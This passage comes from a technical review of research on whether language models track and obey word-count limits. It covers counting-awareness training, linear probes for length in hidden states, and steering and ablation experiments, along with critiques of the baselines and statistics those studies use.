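awareness loss = −(1/|R|) × Σ log P(L(τ) | τ, counting instruction)

The sum runs over every text τ in the collection R, L(τ) is the true word count of τ, and P is the probability the model assigns to that count given the text and the instruction. The loss includes only the answer's tokens, so the model does not learn to imitate the text.

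For a single 300-word text, the loss is −log P(300). A model with no information about the length might spread its probability evenly over every number from 1 to 4,000, which gives a loss of log 4,000, or about 8.3. If it spreads its probability evenly over only the 61 numbers from 270 to 330, the loss falls to log 61, or about 4.1. If it gives 300 a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7.

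A model can therefore make progress without counting exactly. That matters here, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct loses an exact count of identical letters after 21. But the loss depends only on the probability of the true count, so a model that is nearly certain of 299 does no better than one that is equally certain of 900. (This treats the number as a single unit. Where a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a model gets some credit for a correct first digit.)

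Because the original prompt is gone, the model cannot simply report the requested length as its count, the way GLM-4-9B-Chat did in the *LIFEBench* self-reports. The task should therefore teach the model something about the text itself.

What the training teaches may depend on whether the instruction comes before or after the text, which the paper leaves unclear. The main description puts it after, referring to "the text above", but the full prompt in the appendix puts it first. If the instruction comes last, the model has to process the text before the request for a count appears. One way to do well is to encode length in the hidden states of any text, which might carry over to text that the model is writing. If the instruction comes first, the model can learn to track words only when asked, so there is much less reason to expect any change in ordinary writing.

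### What happened to compliance

Zhang and colleagues made an awareness-only model by training it on the counting task alone. They then applied reinforcement learning with the length reward to that model and compared the result with models that went through the same reinforcement learning without learning to count first.

The training data came from 8,732 prompts with exact limits between 10 and 4,000 words, almost two-thirds of them at 500 words or fewer. The paper describes the awareness-only training as relabelling "our datasets", in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses. If so, the models trained this way practised on DeepSeek-R1's writing rather than their own.

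These are the *LIFEBench* Length Scores for limits under 4,000 words:

| Model | Original | Counting only | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 46.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | slightly higher | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 40.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | slightly lower | 67.4 |

Training on counting alone changed the scores very little. If every response fell short by the same percentage, a score of 40.9 would mean missing a 200-word request by 35.8 words, and a score of 40.7 would mean missing it by 36.0. For Qwen2.5-3B, the same calculation gives an improvement of about 0.7 words. Reinforcement learning alone raised the four scores by about 18 points on average.

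Models that had learned to count before the reinforcement learning did better than models that had not. Zhang and colleagues report an advantage on all four, averaging 3.93 points. Again assuming uniform shortfalls, a gain of that size near a score of 64 would reduce the miss on a 200-word request from about 18 words to 15. If it holds up, this improvement is real but modest compared with the effect of the reinforcement learning itself. The models that learned to count first still scored 2.95 points lower on average than those trained with LARFT, which combines counting and reinforcement learning throughout training.

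### Why the earlier correlation pointed the other way

The null result is surprising because Xiao and colleagues had linked poor compliance to poor estimates of length. In *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much of the error comes from bad counting.

They divided meeting a limit into four abilities: identifying the words, counting them, planning how many to give each part, and ending the text where the model estimates the target to be. They measured an error for each ability in GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and other models larger than those in the LARFT study.

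To get a model's own estimate of its length, Yuan and colleagues had it write running counts into its text at regular intervals. Suppose the request is for 200 words, and the model's plan and final count both come to 200, but the text has 260 words. The model planned the right length and stopped when its count matched the plan, so the whole overrun comes from misidentifying or miscounting words. Across their tests, the researchers ranked counting as the largest source of error and planning as the smallest.

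That ranking implies that a model that learned to count should have improved more than one that learned anything else. But the ranking comes from dividing a model's total error among the four abilities in proportion to the error measured for each, which doesn't test what would happen if one of them improved. It also describes a model that writes down its counts as it goes, so a wrong count stays in the text and can cause errors in the next sentence. An ordinary response contains no such counts, and a model may miss the limit without miscounting.

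Xiao and colleagues found a correlation across models, or units of length, that differ in many other ways. Training one model to count comes much closer to changing a single ability, so the LARFT experiment is stronger evidence about whether better counting makes a model keep to a limit.

The counting task doesn't reward a model for comparing how much it has written with the requested length, or for stopping at the right place. Counting practice alone could therefore improve compliance only if the model could already do both and lacked only an accurate count. The near-zero change in compliance is evidence against that, provided that the models did learn to count better.

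### Did the models learn to count?

It is hard to tell whether they did, because the paper's text does not compare the model's counts of new texts before and after awareness-only training. Zhang and colleagues describe the training as "enhancing the internal representation of length", but they did not probe this model and seem to infer the better representation from having trained for it.

The improvement may well have been small. The task requires the model to give the total without working it out in steps, and Yuan and colleagues found that models make large errors when they count this way. Models were much more accurate when they wrote out the count in short steps. The model also learns from only the few tokens of the answer for each text. If the counting stage used the settings listed for the paper's other supervised fine-tuning, with three passes through the data in batches of 64, it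 updated the weights about 400 times.

A model could also reduce the awareness loss without learning to track words. Only about one in seven of the training texts was longer than 1,000 words, so a model could beat a uniform guess by learning which lengths are common. It could improve further by judging length from the number of paragraphs. Neither method would help it much to stop at 200 words.

Still, something evidently changed, because the later reinforcement learning worked better on all four models. The counting may not be responsible, since these models also had an additional stage of training. As a rough control, Zhang and colleagues gave the same four models ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses of the requested length, followed by reinforcement learning. On average, these models scored 1.9 points below those that had reinforcement learning alone, and only Llama-3.2-3B gained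 from the extra stage. So not just any supervised stage produces the benefit.

This control is imperfect because the fine-tuning lowered the average Length Score from 46 to 32, and the reinforcement learning had to recover that loss before it could show any gain. Counting practice did not change the starting score. A closer control would use the same texts and answer format, but shuffle the word counts so that each text had the wrong one. If models prepared this way also gained 3.93 points, learning to count would not explain the gain.

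### Noise, and two averages that do not add up

Zhang and colleagues generated the test responses with some randomness, so even two tests of the same model would give different scores. As a rough estimate, if the scores of single responses have a standard deviation of 35 points and the test used the 2,880 *LIFEBench* prompts with exact limits below 4,000 words, the difference between two tests would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The changes of −0.2 and +0.8 are smaller than that, so the pattern of Qwen models rising and Llama models falling is probably due to chance.

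The advantage of 3.93 points is too large for this kind of noise. But training is also random, and a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model. The paper describes no repeated training runs and gives no error bars in its main table, so there is no direct way to know how large those differences are. Halving the weight on the counting loss in the joint method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 4.9 points, so a moderate change to a setting can move the score by more than the advantage. The best evidence for a real advantage is that it appeared on all four models. If counting practice had no effect and each result were a coin toss, all four models would show an advantage one time in sixteen.

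The reported average gains also don't match the paper's main table. If counting first adds 3.93 points to reinforcement learning and the joint method adds another 2.95, the joint method should beat reinforcement learning alone by 6.88 points. In the table, the average difference in Length Score is 9.47.

The averages may use a measure other than Length Score, since the paper doesn't always use "point" to mean a point of Length Score. For example, the headline gain of 20.92 points for LARFT matches the average of a 27.4-point rise in Length Score, a 22.7-point rise in the LongBench-Write length score, and a 12.7-word fall in mean absolute error on a benchmark of short texts. But the difference between the joint method and reinforcement learning alone is 4.59 by that mixed average and 7.12 by the average deviation from the requested length, and neither matches 6.88. Length Score remains the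 most likely measure, because the individual scores quoted for the awareness-only models match the Length Scores in the main table. In that case, at least one of the two averages is wrong, or some of the scores behind them come from different runs.

The discrepancy makes the size of the effect uncertain but doesn't reverse the finding. If 3.93 and the table are both correct, learning to count first accounts for about two-fifths of the joint method's advantage over reinforcement learning. If 2.95 is correct, the share is closer to seven-tenths.

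Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining deficit to the model's sense of length decaying during reinforcement learning unless counting practice continues. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report testing the model's counting again at the end, which would be an easy check. The joint method also differs in having the model count the words in its own latest responses, which may suit it better than a fixed set of texts by DeepSeek-R1.

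### A missing representation or a missing connection?

The paper explains why models miss limits in two ways. Its introduction attributes the problem to the lack of an internal representation of length, while its discussion of the awareness-only models attributes it to a better representation failing to change behaviour.

Giving models a representation of length did not improve compliance straight away, though it should have if that were all they lacked. According to the paper's figures, reinforcement learning worked somewhat better with counting practice than without it. It should have worked equally well either way if the representation were already good enough and only its connection to behaviour were missing.

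The sizes of the effects suggest that the larger problem is a missing connection between the models' information about length and what they write. Reinforcement learning raised scores by about 18 points in models that had never practised counting. Counting practice added perhaps 4 points to that gain, and nothing on its own. The models seem to have had, or could easily acquire, enough information about length to comply much better than they did. The accuracy of this information seems to have become a limit only once training had led them to use it.

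This is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning may itself improve a model's representation of length. It could also make a model keep to limits more often without a running count of words. For example, the model might learn that a 500-word answer usually has five paragraphs and plan for five.

A model could learn to count the words in a finished text and still have no usable count while it writes, a possibility that neither diagnosis allows for. Xiao and colleagues supplied that count by pausing generation at the end of each sentence, inserting the true length so far, and letting the model continue. When models summarized government reports to a word target, this reduced the mean absolute error from 33 words to 16 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 61 to 21 for Qwen3-8B, without changing the models' weights.

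Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Teaching it to state word counts slightly lowered its compliance, while writing the count into its text halved its error. So the model can act on a count it can read. It seems to lack an equally usable count of its own while writing, and the counting task may never have given it one. If so, the gap is partly between being able to state a text's word count and being able to track it while writing, and not only between knowing the length and acting on it.

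The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different tasks and scores. The prompt in the feedback experiment also explained the counter, which may have made the model attend more to length in general. Feedback also did not always help. When the targets were in tokens, Qwen3-4B's average error on the same reports rose from 58 to 61 with feedback, even though more of its summaries landed within 10 tokens of the target.

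## What length information can be read from a model's hidden states?

The counting experiment left open whether a model keeps a usable count while it writes. Probes are a more direct test because they use the model's hidden states instead of its answers. Three studies have found a good deal of length information with probes, but the relevance of these findings to length limits depends on what else could have produced the same scores.

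### What a probe has to beat

Suppose a probe predicts the length of a model's answers and misses by 40 tokens on average. That is impressive if the answers range from 50 to 2,000 tokens. It is worthless if they all have between 200 and 280, because someone who always guessed 240 would do better. A length probe needs at least five comparisons:

| Comparison | What a good score might mean without it |
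|---|---|
| A constant guess, such as the median length | The lengths vary so little that any sensible guess does well |
| A countdown from a forecast made before the response begins | The probe combines an early forecast with the current position, and the text since then has added nothing |
| The same probe trained on shuffled lengths | The probe exploits a quirk of the data and not a link between hidden states and lengths |
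| A prediction from surface features of the prompt | Long questions get long answers |
| The requested length held fixed | The probe reads the number in the prompt, and the model roughly obeys it |

None of the three studies makes all five.

### The running count

Moon and colleagues looked for the running count in models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The models shortened single news sentences, and the reference summaries averaged 45% of the original length. At the nth token of each summary, the researchers saved the values each layer computed and trained a small neural network to predict n from them.

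The best predictions came from the output of the second layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. R² was between 0.94 and 0.99 in 26 of 27 combinations of model and prompt (0 would be no better than always guessing the average position). Later layers usually did worse. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, R² fell from 0.99 in the second layer to about 0.8 in the last.

Asking for a particular length made little difference to how well length could be read from the hidden states. For Llama-2-70B, R² was 0.99 with a prompt that set no limit, 0.99 with one that gave the number of tokens to delete, and 0.97 with one that also gave the lengths of the original and of the desired summary.

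The most detailed prompt seemed to change how Llama-2-13B stores the position. Of the 5,120 numbers in its second-layer attention output, the most informative one predicted the position with an R² of 0.11 when the prompt set no limit and 0.38 when it gave full details. Moon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is internally aware of the limit. They may be right, but the prompts presumably also led to summaries of different lengths, and R² depends on the range of positions in the data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

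An R² of 0.99 would mean a larger error in tokens for a 200-word summary than for a single sentence. If positions run evenly from 1 to 30, the typical error is about 0.9 tokens, but if they run evenly from 1 to 300, it is about 9 tokens. Results from single sentences also don't establish whether R² would stay that high for longer texts.

### Why position is easy to read

A transformer's hidden states can reveal token position even before training. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors instead of text to a transformer with random weights and no explicit information about token order. A probe could still estimate each vector's position in a sequence of 512, and its estimates improved as the researchers added layers.

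This works because attention takes an average. In an untrained model, the token at position m spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and the m − 1 tokens before it, so its attention output is roughly the average of m random vectors. The more vectors go into an average, the closer it stays to zero. Chi and colleagues derive

variance of the attention output at position m = d²σ⁴ / m,

where d is the number of entries in a hidden state and σ is the standard deviation of the random weights. A typical entry at position 100 is therefore a tenth of the size of one at position 1, and a probe can estimate m from size alone. In a trained model, the researchers found much the same pattern in the lowest layer, while the higher layers departed from it.

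Ordinary training makes position easier to read from the hidden states. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on normal text, again with no explicit information about order. Their probe did no better than chance at the first layer but could read position within four layers. By the middle of the network, it did about as well as on a model given each token's position explicitly. Its estimates became less precise further into the text.

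The summarization task requires slightly more, since the count has to start at the summary and not at the beginning of the prompt. But a token's distance from the end of the prompt could be estimated from the share of its attention that goes to the prompt, which shrinks as the summary gets longer. A score near 0.99 is therefore roughly what one would expect from any transformer, whether or not it keeps to length limits. Moon and colleagues do not report results for an untrained copy of each model, which would have been a natural baseline.

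### The expected final length

The final length is harder to get for free, because it depends on text that the model has not written yet. Merzouk and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict it from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and another to predict at every token how many tokens remain. They used three main models and seven datasets, and each probe read all the layers at once. These are the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens:

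| Dataset | Final length: constant guess | Final length: probe | Remaining: constant guess | Remaining: countdown | Remaining: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up to a number | 150 | 30 | 118 | 30 | 34 |
| Counting down from a number | 150 | 5 | 118 | 5 | 4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59 | 42 | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 166 | 115 | 151 | 123 | 110 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 204 | 117 | 172 | 123 | 124 |
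| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 212 | 142 | 188 | 129 | 131 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 58 | 44 | 61 | 61 | 50 |

The probe predicted the final length better than the constant guess on every dataset, and the same was true for the other two models. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was 57% to 88% of the constant guess's. The gain on GSM8K looks modest partly because random sampling alone accounts for about 35 tokens of the error.

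About half of the GSM8K gain requires no access to the model. When Merzouk and colleagues predicted answer lengths from only the length and wording of each problem, the error was 50.5 tokens, about midway between the errors of the constant guess and the probe. The rest of the gain may come from the model representing the number of steps a problem requires, which would predict length well, rather than length itself. They ran this comparison for only one model and one dataset.

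The length of a response can be predictable when the model has worked out almost nothing of what it will say. In the Parity task from *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model has to say whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The model works through the sequence digit by digit, so the length of its reasoning should depend mostly on the length of the sequence, and a probe could predict it from that length alone. But a probe for the answer stayed near chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit.

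Lengths can also be predictable even if the writing model doesn't represent them. The *Length Value Model* study trained a separate language model to forecast the lengths of responses, and its largest version was off by an average of 9.8% for mathematics and 17.1% for general instructions. Because training adjusted the whole forecasting model, its accuracy shows how much can be learned about length from the text. Merzouk and colleagues left the writing model unchanged and used only a linear formula, so their weaker result is better evidence of what that model represents.

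The main weakness of this evidence about length limits is that the natural-language prompts don't set any. The probe therefore predicts how much the model usually writes in reply to that kind of question, and doesn't measure whether the model would obey a limit. The same is true of the earlier probes of Dong and colleagues, who took their prompts from collections of everyday chat requests. If the user asked for 200 words and the model would normally write 300, these experiments don't show whether the forecast would move to 200, stay at 300 and correctly predict an overrun, or move part of the way.

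The two counting datasets come closer, since "count from 0 to 200" fixes the length of the response. But the training and test sets both contain one prompt for every number from 0 to 300, so the probes were trained on every test prompt, and low errors there are not very informative.

### Revising the forecast

A probe can beat a constant guess more easily when it predicts the remaining length, because that length falls by one with every token and position is easy to read from the hidden states. A fairer baseline is a countdown, which takes the length predicted at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written.

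On GSM8K, the constant guess is off by 70 tokens, the countdown by 44 and the probe by 37. An early forecast and a count of tokens are therefore enough to get nearly four-fifths of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. The remaining fifth suggests that the hidden states gain some information about length as the model writes its answer. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset tested, the probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, roughly tied in two, and did worse in five.

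As a control, Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the remaining lengths within each GSM8K response and trained the same kind of probe on them. Its error was 67.6 tokens, hardly better than the constant guess. The original probe must therefore be using information about position in the response.

The probe could get some of its accuracy by recognising familiar phrases. Answers to mathematics problems tend to end in similar ways, so a probe that detects a closing phrase can predict that few tokens remain. A probe that read only the current token, before any layer had processed it, did far worse than the full probe, so the current token alone does not explain the full probe's accuracy. The most recent sentence might, but the paper does not test a predictor that reads only the most recent words.

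All these results also exclude responses that reached a cutoff of 1,024 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, that removed about a third of the responses to OpenThoughts-1k and about 15% of those to MATH. Because the longest responses were excluded, the study cannot show whether a model's hidden states indicate that a very long response is coming.

### Does a probe carry over to other tasks?

A probe that detects a general signal for length should also work on datasets it wasn't trained on. Merzouk and colleagues tested the remaining-length probes this way, counting a success whenever a probe beat the best constant guess for the new dataset. Probes trained on natural language succeeded in 29 of 44 tests. Those trained on the counting tasks succeeded in 2 of 28 tests, and in none of the 22 that used natural language.

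The successes were often small. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K missed by 164 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 172 for a constant guess and 122 for a probe trained on MMLU-Pro. These probes evidently read some information that is shared across tasks and a lot that isn't.

The probe trained on counting down had an error of only 4 tokens on that task but 184 on counting up, far worse than the constant guess. It may have learned to read the number the model is currently writing instead of the remaining length. That number falls with the remaining length when the model counts down, but rises as the remaining length shrinks when it counts up.

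This study did not test whether a probe trained on ordinary questions also works on prompts that set a length limit. That would be a useful next step, because a probe trained on prompts without limits cannot have learned to copy the user's number.

### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" when they are about to question what they just wrote. Merzouk and colleagues examined all 55 occurrences of "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K problems. At that token, the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average. At comparable positions in other responses, it fell by 0.7 tokens, close to the one-token drop of a plain countdown.

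In one answer, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the predicted number of remaining tokens had dropped to 7 as the model finished stating a result. It then rose to 71 at the paragraph break and to 277 at "Wait", when about 800 tokens actually remained. The prediction evidently rose when the model changed direction, but it was far too low both before and after.

The jump in the probe's prediction at "Wait" could mean that the hidden states encode that more work remains, but the word alone could explain it equally well. In the probe's training data, a long stretch of text usually follows "Wait", so the probe could have learned to add some tokens whenever it detects that word. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since their comparison positions matched the "Wait" tokens in how far into the response they came and in how accurate the probe was on that response, but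 not in the word itself. One could check by finding places where the model writes "Wait" and then stops soon after. If the prediction still jumped by 73 there, the word alone would be responsible.

### Probes on models that have a limit to meet

Zhang and colleagues probed models that had been asked for a particular length. They gave 100 *LIFEBench* prompts, in English and Chinese and with targets between 128 and 512 words, to three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, one trained with reinforcement learning on length, and one with the full LARFT training. At each layer, they fitted one linear probe to predict the response's actual length from the first generated token and another to predict it from the last. They scored each probe by the correlation between predicted and actual lengths.

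At the first token, the early layers were almost useless, and the correlation rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. This broadly agrees with the other studies. Dong and colleagues could read the expected length best from the middle layers, and Merzouk and colleagues found that most of the improvement in Qwen3-4B came in the middle third of the network. At the last token, where the final length equals the running count, the correlation was already high at layer 2. This fits what Moon and colleagues found and is roughly what one would expect from the architecture.

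The LARFT model had the highest correlations at both tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training improved the model's length planning as well as its basic awareness of length.

The sample is small for that conclusion. Each fit used about 80 responses to set 3,584 weights, one for every number in the hidden state. The researchers limited overfitting by penalising large weights and testing on responses outside the fit, but the correlation estimate is still noisy with only 100 responses. If the measured correlation were 0.7, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.79.

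A more serious problem would remain even with a larger sample. The paper argues that predicting the actual length tests the model's state relative to its own behaviour, not its understanding of the instruction. But the two are hard to separate when the model partly follows the instruction. *LIFEBench* has only three targets in this range (128, 256 and 512 words). A probe that only identified which target was in the prompt would predict the actual length fairly well, and its predictions would improve the more closely the model followed the instruction.

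We can estimate how much better. Suppose the hidden state contains the requested length and nothing else about length, and the model's errors average out to zero at each target. The best possible probe then has a correlation of

r = √( Var(requested) / (Var(requested) + Var(error)) ).

The paper reports how far each version of the model was from its targets on *LIFEBench*. If the three targets are equally common and the percentage errors follow a bell curve, the formula gives:

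| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average deviation from the target | Correlation from reading only the request |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% | 0.77 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 17.2% | 0.91 |
| LARFT | 10.8% | 0.96 |

The correlation rises steeply even though the hidden states in this example contain the same information in all three versions. The deviations come from a wider range of targets than the probing prompts, so the exact values are only a rough guide. But LARFT would still rank first if it had only made the model comply with the requested length, without changing how the model represents it. The same applies at the last token, since the requested length may well be readable there too.

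Because of the confound, layer 10 could also simply be the point at which the number from the prompt has reached the position where the response begins. Zhang and colleagues instead describe planning a length as a high-level function that needs deep processing.

Holding the requested length fixed would separate these possibilities. A researcher could collect several hundred responses to different prompts that all request 256 words, and check whether a probe at the first token can predict which responses will run to 320 words and which will stop at 200. The probe couldn't use the requested number to distinguish them, since it is the same every time. If the probe still succeeded, and did better than a prediction from the prompt's surface features, the hidden state would contain a forecast that differs from the request. Correct forecasts of overruns would be especially interesting, because they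 would show that the hidden state contains a sign that the model will exceed the requested length before it writes a word. The test needs a model that often misses the requested length, so the original Qwen2.5-7B would suit it better than the LARFT version.

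## Does the model use the length information that can be read from it?

An overrun could be perfectly predictable from a hidden state without that information affecting the response, because later layers might not use it. No probe can rule this out, so researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model stops earlier or later. Merzouk and colleagues and Moon and colleagues both did this, and some models in each study wrote more or less as a result. Neither result shows that a model relies on the same information when its hidden states are left unchanged.

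### Why readable information can go unused

Suppose a hidden state contains just two numbers: how many hundreds of words the model has written, and how complete the content is on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe with weights (100, 0) reads the word count perfectly. But if the next layer computes its stopping score as 0 × the first number + 3 × the second, the count has no effect on when the model stops.

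*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the problem to how researchers train probes. They train the probe after the model, with separate weights and on a separate task, so its success is evidence about the hidden state, not about what the model's later layers do with it. In one experiment Belinkov reviews, researchers trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still sometimes predict it from the hidden states.

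Length is especially likely to be readable from a model that doesn't use it, because a probe can read position even from a transformer with random weights, which hasn't been trained to use that information.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tests this with hidden states that lack the target property. It reports that probe accuracy was about 50%, or chance, when the property was unrelated to the model's main task, and rose as the two became more correlated. A length probe might likewise be detecting the number of steps that a problem requires. For such reasons, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening in the model.

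### Steering, ablation and patching

The main interventions test different things:

| Method | What the researcher does | What a change in behaviour suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a direction to the hidden states | Later layers respond to that direction | The push may be unlike anything that happens in normal use |
| Ablation | Removes whatever the hidden states contain along that direction | The model was relying on something there | Other information may disappear too, or the model may have a second copy |
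| Patching | Swaps in the values that would go with a different length | The model treats those values as a length | The swap may bring in other differences between the texts |

For a probe with weights w, ablation replaces the hidden state h with

h − (w·h / w·w) w.

The probe then gives the same reading for every text. If the model keeps to limits as well as before, it may not have needed the information, or it may have had it elsewhere. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that, in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, removing the directions that encoded the correct answer did not lower performance as expected, probably partly because the hidden states held several copies of the same information. This could easily happen with length, since a later layer can work out the position again from its own attention.

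Earlier interventions on grammar gave mixed results. In one study that Belinkov describes, adjusting hidden states with a probe for singular and plural made a language model better at matching verbs to their subjects. Another study removed parts of speech and other properties from the hidden states, and found that removing a property that was easy to read did not always do much harm.

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use the character count that Gurnee and colleagues found in it, based on an ablation test and a patching test. In the ablation test, the researchers removed the few dimensions that hold the count and, for comparison, the same number of random dimensions. Removing the count made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the patching test, they took a 42-character line, subtracted the average hidden state for that count and added the average for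 another count. They also changed the count at the previous token to match. Changing only six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

No comparable pair of tests exists for word limits. The closest experiments concern the length of answers to mathematics problems and of one-sentence summaries.

### Pushing along the probe's direction

Merzouk and colleagues took their probe for the number of tokens remaining and used its weights as a steering direction. Llama-3.1-8B answered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems while the researchers added α times the direction (scaled to length 1) to one layer's hidden state at every token. These are the average response lengths in tokens, with a cutoff at 1,024:

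| Layer | α = −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 318 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 111 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 | 741 |

At layer 24, responses got steadily longer as α rose, from 155 tokens at −8 to 283 at +8. The text also stayed fairly normal over that range. The typical probability that the unsteered model assigned to each token was 84% for unsteered responses and never fell below about 73% for steered ones. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were still correct, so some of the shorter ones may have left out necessary work.

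Pushes at the other two layers had different effects. At layer 8, pushes of −4 and +4 both made responses shorter. A push of −8 produced about 22 tokens of text, and the unsteered model gave that text a typical probability of only 3% or 4% per token. At layer 16, a push of +4 made two-thirds of the responses run to the cutoff. One possible reason is that hidden states usually grow larger in later layers, so the same push may disturb layer 8 more than layer 24. Another is that the probe read all the layers together, so the weights it gave to one layer need not be a good length direction for that layer alone. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing the results, so the orderly pattern needs to be replicated on another model or dataset.

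They also did not steer with random directions for comparison. They note that the opposite effects of positive and negative pushes at layer 24 are consistent with a genuine length direction, but many other directions would show the same pattern. If u is the direction that raises the score of the end-of-sequence token, then adding α times any direction v changes that score, to a first approximation, by α(u·v). One sign of α will lengthen responses and the other will shorten them, unless v is exactly at right angles to u. A random direction would probably have a small effect, since its cosine with u is typically about 1/64 in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Running the same test with a few dozen random directions would check this.

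Even with that control, steering would show only that the model can respond to a push in this direction. Merzouk and colleagues make this point under the heading "Usability is not use". They write that showing the model normally uses its estimate would require ablating or patching the activity along the direction during ordinary generation. They avoid the word "plan" for the same reason.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found a more specific effect in models that reason before they answer. They subtracted the average hidden state for the easiest mathematics problems from the average for harder ones to get a steering direction. Subtracting up to a fifth of this difference during steering shortened the reasoning but left the length of the final answer unchanged. Steering also changed the score of the token that ends the reasoning,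 so it evidently affects when the model stops reasoning.

These pushes are small compared with the natural difference between easy and hard problems, which makes it more likely that the model responds to the same direction in normal use. But the direction comes from difficulty, so it may represent how hard a problem is and affect length only through that. The effects on accuracy fit this interpretation, since shortening the reasoning generally lowered accuracy, while a moderate push toward longer reasoning raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 55%. Merzouk and colleagues' direction could similarly represent the amount of work left in a problem. A model might use such a signal constantly and still fail to keep to a 200-word limit, because that limit depends on the number of words.

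### Scaling single units

Moon and colleagues intervened on the running count instead. They ranked the 5,120 numbers in Llama-2-13B's second-layer attention output, which they call hidden units, by how well each one predicted the token's position. They then multiplied the best predictors by a fixed factor at every token of the summary. As a control, they did the same to the units that predicted position worst. The effect on one summary of a 22-word sentence, in words, was:

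| Factor | Ten best predictors | Ten worst predictors |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 19 | 7 |
| −5 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 (no change) | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 |

The direction of the effect makes sense if the model compares a running count with a target. If these units have larger values later in the text, multiplying them by 10 makes the summary look longer to the model than it is, so the model should stop sooner. Multiplying by −10 should make it look shorter. The same units also affected length in translation and in writing the last sentence of a story, so they do not seem specific to summaries.

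However, a factor of 10 takes the units far outside their normal range and sometimes broke the output. With a factor of −10, which should lengthen summaries, one summary was "S." and another was the single string "AssBlewUpNatGasPipEgy." The control is also weaker than it looks. If the worst predictors have values near zero, multiplying them by 10 leaves them near zero, and the summary would stay the same whatever those units do. A fairer comparison would use units with equally large values but no relation to position.

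Before fine-tuning, scaling could both lengthen and shorten summaries only when the prompt gave the lengths of the original and the desired summary. When the prompt set no limit, or gave only the number of tokens to delete, scaling by positive factors did not shorten the summaries.

Llama-2-7B responded to scaling much as Llama-2-13B did, but the newer models that Moon and colleagues tested did not. They attribute the difference to grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several of a layer's parallel attention units share keys and values, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens to attend to and what to take from them. In the Llama-2 models that responded, each unit has its own keys and values. The newer models also differ from Llama-2 in their training data and many other ways, so the attention design may not be the cause.

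Whatever the cause, position was about as easy to read in the newer models, with an R² of 0.97 or 0.98 for Llama-3-8B. This is the clearest case so far in which a probe could easily read length information, but changing the units that best predicted it had little effect on output length.

### Did fine-tuning connect the information to behaviour?

After fine-tuning on sentence summaries, the newer models responded to scaling too. The length information may already have been there, and fine-tuning may have trained the later layers to use it. That would fit the LARFT study, where training on the limits greatly improved compliance even in models that had not been trained to count.

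But fine-tuning may have changed the units themselves. Moon and colleagues give figures for single units in Llama-2-13B, which show how well the units predict position on their own (R²):

| Prompt | Best unit, before | Best unit, after | Average of best 30, before | Average of best 30, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Tokens to delete | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
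| Full lengths | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Before fine-tuning, all the units together could predict position almost perfectly, so fine-tuning can have added little information. It seems to have concentrated the information in fewer units. If the same happened in the newer models, scaling a handful of units would have changed only a small part of the count before fine-tuning and a much larger part afterwards. The later layers might have used the count just as much before fine-tuning as after it.

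The results for the prompt with full lengths give some support to the first reading, because the three best units were the same before and after fine-tuning, and the top one predicted position hardly any better afterward. But the average for the best 30 more than doubled, and this model responded to scaling even without fine-tuning. The table therefore does not show which change made the newer models respond.

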